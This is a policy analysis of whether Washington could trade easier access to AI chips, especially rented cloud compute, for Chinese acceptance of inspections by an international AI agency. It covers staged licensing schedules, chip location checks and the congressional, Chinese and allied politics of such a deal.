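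Rhodium Group separates "transactional" controls, which Washington uses for bargaining, from "foundational" ones, which it uses to hold back Chinese chip production. It puts the 2025 curbs on design software in the transactional group and the controls on chipmaking machines in the foundational one. Nvidia has lobbied to sell chips to China, but it would want Washington to keep restricting machines, since selling them to China would help Huawei compete with it. High-bandwidth memory raises much the same problem, because each delivery would let Huawei finish more of its own chips.

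Instead of loosening chip controls, Washington could offer tariff cuts, which would help China's economy without adding directly to its AI capabilities. But the two governments already use tariffs in their bargaining over minerals and fentanyl, and Washington cannot trade the same cut for inspections as well.

Washington could also offer limited access to American models. Chatham House suggests controlling who can use a model, what they can ask it and how often. It proposes these controls for restricting adversaries, but Washington could also use them to grant China a little access while keeping the daily limit too low for large-scale distillation. Shared safety research would be an even smaller concession. The two governments have already discussed common testing standards and safety protocols without any concession in exchange, so Washington should not expect much in return for them.

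Limits on American AI development may be what Beijing would value most. Unlike chip concessions, they would reduce the dangers that the agency is supposed to address. But if China secretly ignored a six-month American pause, the United States could lose nearly all of its lead of about six and a half months. It could resume training the next day but would not recover the lost time.

### Why Washington can cut off rented chips but not recall shipped ones

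When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, the data centre's owner keeps the machines and controls the accounts, network and electricity, so the owner can stop the work by closing an account. Washington has power over the owner because the owner needs licences and future chips. The November rule extends that power to chips already in place (National Law Review, 2026). Washington would have the firmest control if Chinese companies rented from American cloud providers, which must obey US law wherever their data centres are.

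Once a chip is in a Chinese company's own data centre, Washington can only refuse to send more. Belfield thinks this is still a serious penalty, because new generations arrive so quickly that nobody can stockpile enough chips to stay competitive for long. He is probably right about the most advanced models. But ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s when Nvidia was already selling a newer generation, so older chips remain useful for years.

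The difference between renting and shipping is easy to calculate. If China rents 75,000 chips and Washington cuts it off after 180 days, China has had:

75,000 × 180 = 13.5 million chip-days

If Washington ships the same chips and they work for four years, China gets:

75,000 × 1,460 = 109.5 million chip-days

Shipping therefore exposes Washington to about eight times the loss. China could also move its own chips to a military site, which it cannot do with chips in Malaysia.

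Rented access to chips is easier to withdraw than a shipment, but withdrawing it does not undo what China has already done with the chips. A developer can download and keep a finished model, or save a half-trained one and finish training it on other chips.

Sales of chipmaking machines are even harder to reverse, since each machine can help make large numbers of chips for many years. Washington would keep some influence because the machines need servicing. Rhodium Group reported in 2025 that the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron were still servicing equipment that the Chinese foundry SMIC used for advanced chips. Washington would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation to stop this servicing after a breach, or have to use its foreign direct product rules against allies.

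### Making supply a benefit of membership

Washington could ease chip controls in return for particular steps by China, or it could join other countries in supplying chips to every member of an AI agency that meets common standards. Beijing might find common standards easier to accept than a special arrangement with its rival. Because supply would continue rather than end with a final instalment, members would also still have something to lose if they stopped meeting the standards.

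Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement copies a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricts nuclear exports to countries without international safeguards. Only countries that the International AI Agency found compliant could import large quantities of the best chips, and a country that lost access could regain it by complying again. Belfield would begin with a register of the chips. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could be enough to start it. Later phases would add random audits and security features on the chips themselves, and members would withhold chips from outsiders only in the last phase.

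Belfield expects the agency to start with US allies and without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. China could qualify for chips later if others could verify its assurances. He considers this better for Beijing than the present controls, which give it no way to qualify. But China would have to apply under rules written by its rivals.

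*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would license large training runs, AI developers and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the organisation would check that they did so properly. Aviation already has a similar system. If a country's safety oversight falls below international standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar its airlines from operating in the United States.

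China would have a better position in this organisation than in Belfield's. Its own regulators would deal with Chinese companies, and it might get a guaranteed seat on the board if some seats went to the most technically advanced countries, as they do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The proposal's weakness is that China could meet every standard and still receive no chips. Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, because the current controls also depend on other factors. A trade would therefore need a separate American promise to supply certified members.

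*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines safety regulation, shared benefits and controls on exports to non-members. Its proposed agency could expel a country that broke the rules, cutting off its access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join, but notes that the dangers of AI may affect countries regardless of their political system. He also warns that a member might leave with the chips or model weights that others had shared. Some of the benefits he lists, such as subsidised use of models and reserved computing capacity for running them, avoid most of this risk. The other members can withdraw that capacity if it stays in a data centre outside the recipient country.

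All of these plans would provide less leverage over China once it could make enough chips for itself, which Belfield thinks is years if not decades away. O'Keefe says his plan would be "seriously weakened" by Chinese self-sufficiency unless China was already a member.

Trager and colleagues propose a partial solution, in which members would also refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Such a ban could hurt China even if it had plenty of chips, since companies such as the robot maker Unitree earn much of their revenue abroad. But customs officers cannot see which AI system helped to design or run a product, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also warn that if members must enforce these bans to keep their own certificates, the departure of one key market could set off a cascade that weakens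 or ends the arrangement. The United States might well be the first to leave, given how often it has left its own agreements.

### An exchange in steps

A first exchange does not have to wait for a worldwide organisation. Washington and Beijing could start with rented chips in one group of linked data centres, perhaps in Malaysia, and expand the arrangement as inspections succeed. It might work as follows:

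1. *Baseline declaration.* Each country declares its clusters of more than 1,000 advanced chips. China also gives the agency an encrypted list of their exact locations, which the agency can open site by site. Washington starts a freeze on new controls and promises not to use the declarations to pursue smuggled chips.
2. *First inspection.* The agency opens part of the list, and its inspectors count the chips at several sites in each country. They compare the totals with suppliers' sales records.
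3. *First release.* The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses the chosen data centres to rent more compute to Chinese companies. The licence lasts 180 days.
4. *Review.* By a fixed date, the agency reports that China has complied, that it has not, or that inspectors could not tell.
5. *Next release.* If China has complied, the Bureau issues another licence with a higher limit.
6. *Automatic withdrawal.* If the agency does not confirm compliance, the licence expires without any decision in Washington, much as snapback worked in the Iran deal.

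The encrypted list prevents China from quietly changing its declaration after learning which sites the inspectors want to visit. It also prevents Washington from collecting every location on the first day and then abandoning the exchange.

China also needs a remedy if the United States breaks the deal. If the agency confirmed Chinese compliance but Washington refused the next licence, Beijing could suspend inspections at once without breaching the agreement. Washington would then lose the information it had been granting licences to obtain. Neither side could force the other to continue, but both would know what they would immediately lose by stopping.

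### A schedule in numbers

The November rule's threshold of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), or 750 H100s, is a natural starting point. The hypothetical schedule below raises that limit in 180-day stages for one group of linked data centres. In the worst case, China uses all the permitted compute throughout a stage and quits on the last day.

| Stage | Verified step that opens it | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | Most the United States could lose if China quits in this stage |
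|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both countries submit declarations | 12,000,000 | 750 | No compute beyond what the rule already allows |
| 1 | Inspectors confirm the chip counts at the first sites | 120,000,000 | 7,500 | 1.35 million chip-days, or about half a large training run |
| 2 | Inspectors visit more sites at short notice and find no undeclared cluster | 600,000,000 | 37,500 | 6.75 million chip-days, or 2.3 large runs |
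| 3 | Records from data centres match China's reports of its training runs | 1,200,000,000 | 75,000 | 13.5 million chip-days, or 4.6 large runs |
| 4 | The agency reports a further 180 days of compliance | 2,400,000,000 | 150,000 | 27 million chip-days, or 9.2 large runs |

A large run here means 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s by the earlier estimate. For Stage 1, the calculation is:

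7,500 × 180 = 1,350,000 chip-days
1,350,000 ÷ 2,900,000 ≈ 0.47 of a run

Each loss in the table covers one stage. If China quit at the end of Stage 4, it would have used 48.6 million chip-days since the first release, enough for about 17 large runs. But by then Washington would have had about two years of inspections in return.

Stage 2 needs the most care. With 7,500 chips, a Chinese developer would need more than a year for a large run, so it could not finish one before the first review, but with 37,500 it could finish in under 80 days. The Stage 2 licence should therefore require the data centre to report any run of that size before it starts.

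Even at Stage 4, the extra compute would equal only about 3 percent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that China had in October 2026. Using the earlier conversion from compute to time, it would shorten China's lag by less than five days, though a single company that got all of it would gain more.

Such small amounts protect the United States but may not persuade China. Beijing could reasonably refuse to open its data centres for 150,000 chips when its companies had expected to rent 2.8 million. Three more doublings would raise the limit to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than ByteDance and Alibaba had asked for. At that level, China could use enough compute for about 74 large training runs in one stage before Washington cut off access. Washington could offer less compute if it also offered tariff cuts or limits on its own training runs. The current schedule would suit a trial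 with a few inspected sites better than an agreement covering all of China.

The loss would also depend on the details of the cut-off. After a breach in Stage 4, a 90-day grace period like the one in the November rule would give China another 13.5 million chip-days. Each licence should instead require data centres to close the extra accounts on the day it expires.

### Location checks and the H20 dispute

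If Washington shipped chips as part of the exchange, it would want to know where they were. The best-developed method Belfield describes checks a chip's location using the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay before the reply arrives. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 50 kilometres from a computer in Singapore would take about half a millisecond, plus processing time. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

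Delaying a chip's reply can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but it can appear closer only if someone has copied its secret key. The location check can therefore detect that a chip has left Malaysia, but not that a Chinese company is renting it over the internet while it stays there.

Belfield also describes stronger controls. A chip could require a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, which would let the supplier disable it remotely. Manufacturers could also limit how fast chips exchange data, making them hard to combine for a large training run. These features would make shipped chips almost as easy to withdraw as rented ones.

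Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for checking a treaty is also the least developed. On-chip meters that count a chip's operations still lack working prototypes. One estimate is that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to deploy them widely. If work began in 2027, the controls would come into wide use between mid-2032 and 2035, by which time China might need few foreign chips.

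Monitoring rented chips requires much less new technology. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what connections, and Ansari rates these records as usable today. Software has also identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests with ten types of model. But the customers in those tests were not trying to hide what they were doing, and accuracy falls when a customer splits its training among several providers.

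Beijing may refuse chips with built-in monitoring. In 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to verify that their products stayed in authorised locations. Rhodium Group reports that supporters of on-chip tracking considered it more resistant to tampering, while David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, favoured physical audits. On 31 July, just over two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company and asked it to explain suspected "back doors", or hidden ways to track or control the chip, citing the American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

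The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a back door in the H20, and it may have had commercial motives. Earlier that July, Rhodium Group had noted that Beijing could use cybersecurity rules to favour Chinese suppliers, and that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 already technically barred new H20 installations. But the concern is reasonable even if the accusation was false. A Chinese power company would take a real risk by relying on chips that Washington could switch off during a crisis.

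Features that make the chips safer for Washington to sell would therefore make them less attractive to China. An open design that Chinese engineers could examine might help, especially if American data centres had to use it too. The agency's inspectors could also check the chips on site, so that the chips sent no signal to a foreign government. Leaving the chips in a third country would be simpler for a first exchange.

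### How an exchange goes wrong

*Stockpiling before a review.* A government that plans to quit the deal has good reason to take as much as it can first, much as Chinese companies stocked up on high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls. With shipped goods, the sign is that orders exceed what factories or data centres can use. With rented chips, customers might move long training runs forward and download unusual amounts of data in the weeks before a review. Monthly limits would make both harder. However, an honest customer may also hurry if it doubts that Washington will renew the licence.

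*Delayed inspections.* Inspectors may have to wait for visas, or find that a site has closed for maintenance on the day of their visit. One delay proves little, so the agency should publish the time between each request and the inspectors' arrival. If the average rises from five days to 30, China may be gaining time to move chips or erase records. In Stage 4, a 30-day delay would provide 4.5 million chip-days, enough for about one and a half large runs, if the compute continued in the meantime. Washington can remove this incentive to delay by keeping the licence's expiry date fixed however long the inspection takes.

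*Demands to renegotiate.* Nvidia's output could grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. A limit of 150,000 would then fall from about 0.7 percent of that output to 0.15 percent, and Beijing might fairly ask for a higher one. A demand for a further concession in return for an inspection Beijing had already agreed to would be a worse sign. The two sides could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing in advance to tie future limits to Nvidia's output, although China would then receive more compute for each step.

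Washington can also change the terms of the exchange by adding controls elsewhere. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Beijing already considers the November rule contrary to the two leaders' understandings. Beijing would probably treat a similar rule during an exchange as a breach, even if the licences for rented chips continued. The agreement should therefore specify which new controls would violate the freeze.

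China might have undeclared sites if suppliers sold more chips than it had declared, or if a building used far more electricity than its stated purpose would explain. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal the heat of a hidden data centre, but found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training. Another sign would be a Chinese company releasing a model that appears to have needed more compute than any declared run. Better algorithms or distillation could also explain such a model, so it would justify an inspection but not an immediate penalty.

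Inspectors will probably find some undeclared chips even if China's central government is honest, because local governments and private companies make mistakes or hide things from it. The agreement could give China 30 days to correct the record if a site had only slightly more than 1,000 chips. An undeclared cluster of 32,500 H100-equivalents, enough for a large training run in 90 days, should end the licence at once.

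## Securing consent in Washington, Beijing and allied capitals

Trading chip access for inspections would need support from several governments and from US departments that disagree about China. In early December 2026, a US president could still start such a trade without asking Congress, but Congress was close to passing laws that would limit what he could offer.

### What a president can do alone

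The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority to control exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Under the U.S. Code (2023), he must rely on the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence to advise him and approve the criteria for listing items. He can relax a chip control without a vote in Congress. Since August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had to report to Congress each year on some of its licensing, but Morrison Foerster's *Export control transparency act signed into law* (2025) explains that Congress could already request this information.

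The Act does forbid the government to charge a fee "in connection with" a licence application. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) shows how the Trump administration arranged its 25 percent cut of H200 sales around this ban:

1. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, which could otherwise go straight to China.
2. The January 2026 rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them, so they have to enter the country.
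3. A presidential proclamation puts a 25 percent tariff on them as they enter. It relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security.
4. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, consumers and most other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly, and perhaps only, on chips bound for China.

Opponents of this arrangement could argue that the government is bringing in chips in order to tax them, which is not what Section 232 is for, or that the tariff is in effect a licence fee. They could also cite the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. But few people are in a position to sue. A chip exporter that won its case might lose its licences, and two Nvidia shareholders who went to court in January asked only to see company records.

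Relaxing chip controls in exchange for inspections would be easier to defend legally, since China would offer commitments instead of money. Congress is a more serious obstacle than the law.

### The bills in the defence package

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. House and Senate leaders had already approved this, according to people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that year's act, but it has passed one every year for half a century. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, is separate.

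| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips | Cleared for the final defence bill | Removes current chips from the offer, and perhaps rented ones |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill | Makes diversion easier to detect, but makes the chips less attractive to Beijing |
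| MATCH Act | Tell US officials to negotiate tighter machine controls with allies, then apply American controls to foreign companies | Cleared for the final defence bill | Makes machines harder to offer |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give Commerce clearer authority over rented chips | Passed the House but not the Senate | Makes the restriction on rented chips harder to challenge in court, so relief from it is worth more |

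As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would generally have prohibited licences for certain chips unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving them. Eastland describes the latest version as a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call it permanent. An 18-month ban starting at the end of December 2026 would last until mid-2028, about seven months before President Trump leaves office.

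The wording on remote access matters more for a trade, because rented chips are the hardware concession that Washington can most easily withdraw. If the final law bans large-scale renting outright, Washington could not begin the staged exchange until Congress amended the law. If the law lets BIS grant licences, a president could begin the exchange without waiting for Congress.

Trump is unlikely to stop the bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the defence money, including funds for the Iran war, so he will have to sign almost anything in the package. Trump has also repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass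 at up to 65 percent. That estimate is probably too low, given Scott's approval.

### How the Nvidia controversy changed the politics

A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had defeated a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. Nvidia led the lobbying that removed it from the 2025 defence bill.

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset who had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a Singapore company and a major Nvidia customer, already faced accusations of sending restricted chips to China, and says there is no evidence that it did. China has denied that the woman has ties to its intelligence services, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen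 Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Huang acknowledged the relationship and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed directors to do so.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators from both parties attacked him. Scott said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

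The controversy has already changed some policies. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its first additions in more than a year. Nvidia stopped selling licensed H200s to China and began requiring some overseas cloud companies to install software that can locate its chips, although an industry group Nvidia belongs to had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

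The strongest American lobby for chip sales has lost much of its influence in Congress. An administration that eased controls now would have to persuade sceptical members that it was doing so in exchange for inspections, not as a favour to Nvidia. Huang testified that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him, but Democratic senators want to know why Trump intervened.

Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration. Some members of both parties want stronger AI safety rules, and more than two dozen have joined a new House caucus on AI safety. But the caucus wants to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership, so its members may not vote for sending chips to China.

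### Treasury and Commerce

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks with China, but BIS is part of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. In The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Bessent says that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen".

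*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Lutnick had blocked action for a year because he feared escalating the trade war, and that Bessent confronted him about it at a White House meeting. The Commerce Department denies that this conversation took place, and Bessent later played down the disagreement.

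If the sources are right about Lutnick's motive, Washington was already weakening enforcement in the hope of calmer trade relations, without asking Beijing for anything on AI. The dispute also means that Bessent could promise licences that Commerce was slow to issue, or Commerce could approve sales that Bessent wanted to save for a negotiation. The president would have to settle the terms with both departments before making an offer. The November rule shows that he can, since Commerce issued it at the direction of Treasury and the National Security Council.

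### Who would gain and lose in China

China's leaders have less trouble getting formal approval. The national legislature approved the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization less than four months after China signed it. But relief from the export controls would hurt companies and policies that the leadership supports.

Technological self-reliance is a central aim of China's current Five-Year Plan. The Korea Times cites a TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80 percent of the domestic AI server market this year, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 percent. Those suppliers could lose many customers if Nvidia sold freely in China.

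Which Chinese companies would gain or lose depends on which controls the US relaxes. Imports of Nvidia chips would hurt Huawei. Imports of high-bandwidth memory would help Huawei but expose the memory maker CXMT to foreign competition. SMIC would welcome better foreign chipmaking machines, but Chinese toolmakers would not. ByteDance and Alibaba mainly want more compute, wherever it comes from. Rented chips may be the easiest offer for Beijing to accept, because they would help the internet companies while displacing fewer Chinese chips from Chinese data centres than imports would.

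MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Chinese authorities do not want any American chips in their AI systems, because Washington could exploit the dependence at any time. They would rather accept weaker training chips for a time. They are therefore wary of the concessions that Washington could most easily withdraw.

Accepting inspectors in return for foreign chips would also embarrass President Xi Jinping, who could appear to have given up sovereignty for goods that Huawei is supposed to replace. He is preparing for the 2027 party congress amid a purge of senior officials. In November the authorities opened an investigation into a fourth member of the Politburo, according to The Straits Times, so few officials will want to propose a deal that rivals could call a surrender.

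Equal inspections in both countries would be easier for Xi to defend. Washington could also announce the export control relief separately, as its own licensing decision. But members of Congress would want to know exactly what China had conceded, and disclosing that could make the deal harder for Xi to defend. The same conflict helped cause the Soviet trade agreement to fail in 1975.

Some Chinese officials might support inspections for safety reasons. MacCarthy points to a new report from a committee of the World Internet Conference, which is affiliated with China's internet regulator. The report assesses the risks of advanced AI much as Western experts do. Chinese experts who share this view could argue that China needs inspections anyway, though they have less influence than the party leadership.

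### What the allies control

Washington cannot ease export controls on chipmaking machines by itself. The Dutch and Japanese governments license exports by ASML and Tokyo Electron, so they would have to agree to new sales. They could also weaken the American bargaining position by allowing more sales without waiting for a deal.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. The MATCH Act would put some of that revenue at risk by restricting sales of immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than ASML's extreme-ultraviolet systems. An earlier version would also have stopped companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The latest version would let them continue if they get American permission.

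Allies have good reason to insist on consultation before Washington offers China relief from the controls. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that the first revenue-sharing deal with the two companies undermined the security argument for the controls. Successive administrations had used that argument to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to accept large economic costs and Chinese anger. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's sales to China in 2027 under American pressure, and Washington then licensed more Nvidia chips for sale there in 2028, a Dutch company would have given up sales to create leverage that mainly benefited an American one.

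Trading export controls for inspections would be easier to justify to allies than trading them for revenue, because allies would also be safer if the inspection agency worked. They might still want a share of the sales or a seat at the negotiations. If the deal used data centres in Malaysia, the Malaysian government would have to admit the inspectors too.

### Protecting the deal from the next president

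A later president could reverse a relaxation of the controls within days, much as Trump abandoned the Iran deal. This is likely to matter because the four releases in the staged exchange would take about two years and Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an exchange that began after January 2027 would finish under his successor.

Congress could make reversal harder by passing a law that required BIS to license a stated amount of compute whenever the agency certified Chinese compliance. The next president could not lawfully refuse the licences unless Congress changed the law. But such a bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and the current leaders of both parties in the House support tighter controls, so it has almost no chance of passing in the next two years. A clause that let the president waive parts of a ban in return for verified inspections is more plausible. It would make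 the exchange lawful without forcing his successor to continue it.

A treaty would be even harder to get approved. It needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all are present, so even with every Democrat in favour it would need 11 Republicans. It would also protect China less than the difficulty of approving it suggests, since presidents withdrew from both the ABM and INF treaties without a vote in Congress.

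Washington could also ask the Netherlands, Japan and the countries that host data centres to sign the agreement. Their signatures would make an American exit more embarrassing, and these countries might continue some cooperation afterwards. This looks more achievable than a treaty, provided Washington consults them early, but it would not guarantee China's supply. European governments stayed in the Iran deal after the United States left in 2018, but many European companies left Iran to avoid American sanctions. The MATCH Act would let Washington override a Dutch or Japanese promise to keep selling machines. China's main protection against an American exit would still be its ability to stop the inspections.

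### Competition from minerals and trade

Trade negotiators may want to use the same concessions for other purposes. If Chinese officials see any new control as a breach of the Busan truce, they may feel that supplying minerals already entitles China to a freeze on new controls and that it need not also accept inspections.

The defence bill could make this conflict worse. If Congress passes it in December, new controls will become law shortly before the truce expires on 10 January 2027. The consultant Paul Triolo expects Beijing to respond with wider restrictions on rare earths and the equipment for producing them. Trump might then need to offer to loosen chip controls just to restore the supply of minerals. An American investigation into Chinese industrial overcapacity, due to end this year, could add a dispute over tariffs.

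Washington has also approved many chip sales without asking for anything on AI in return. By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. If these were mostly H200-class chips, they would provide nearly six times the compute in the last stage of the hypothetical schedule. China could receive them without admitting inspectors if Nvidia resumes sales and Beijing relaxes its limits on purchases.

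Washington could reserve some concessions for AI negotiations. For example, it could offer concessions on tariffs and the Affiliates Rule in trade talks, and offer access to rented compute and memory only in exchange for inspections. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng handle both subjects, so they could agree on this division. It would probably not survive a serious shortage of rare earths, because reopening car factories would be more urgent for the White House than setting up an AI agency.

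A law would be a stronger way to reserve them. If Congress banned certain relief from export controls except in return for verified inspections, no president could trade it for minerals, and Beijing would have less hope of getting it for nothing. The AI OVERWATCH Act would impose the ban, but neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues mention an exception for inspections. To add one, members of Congress would have to vote to allow chip exports to China soon after voting to block them.
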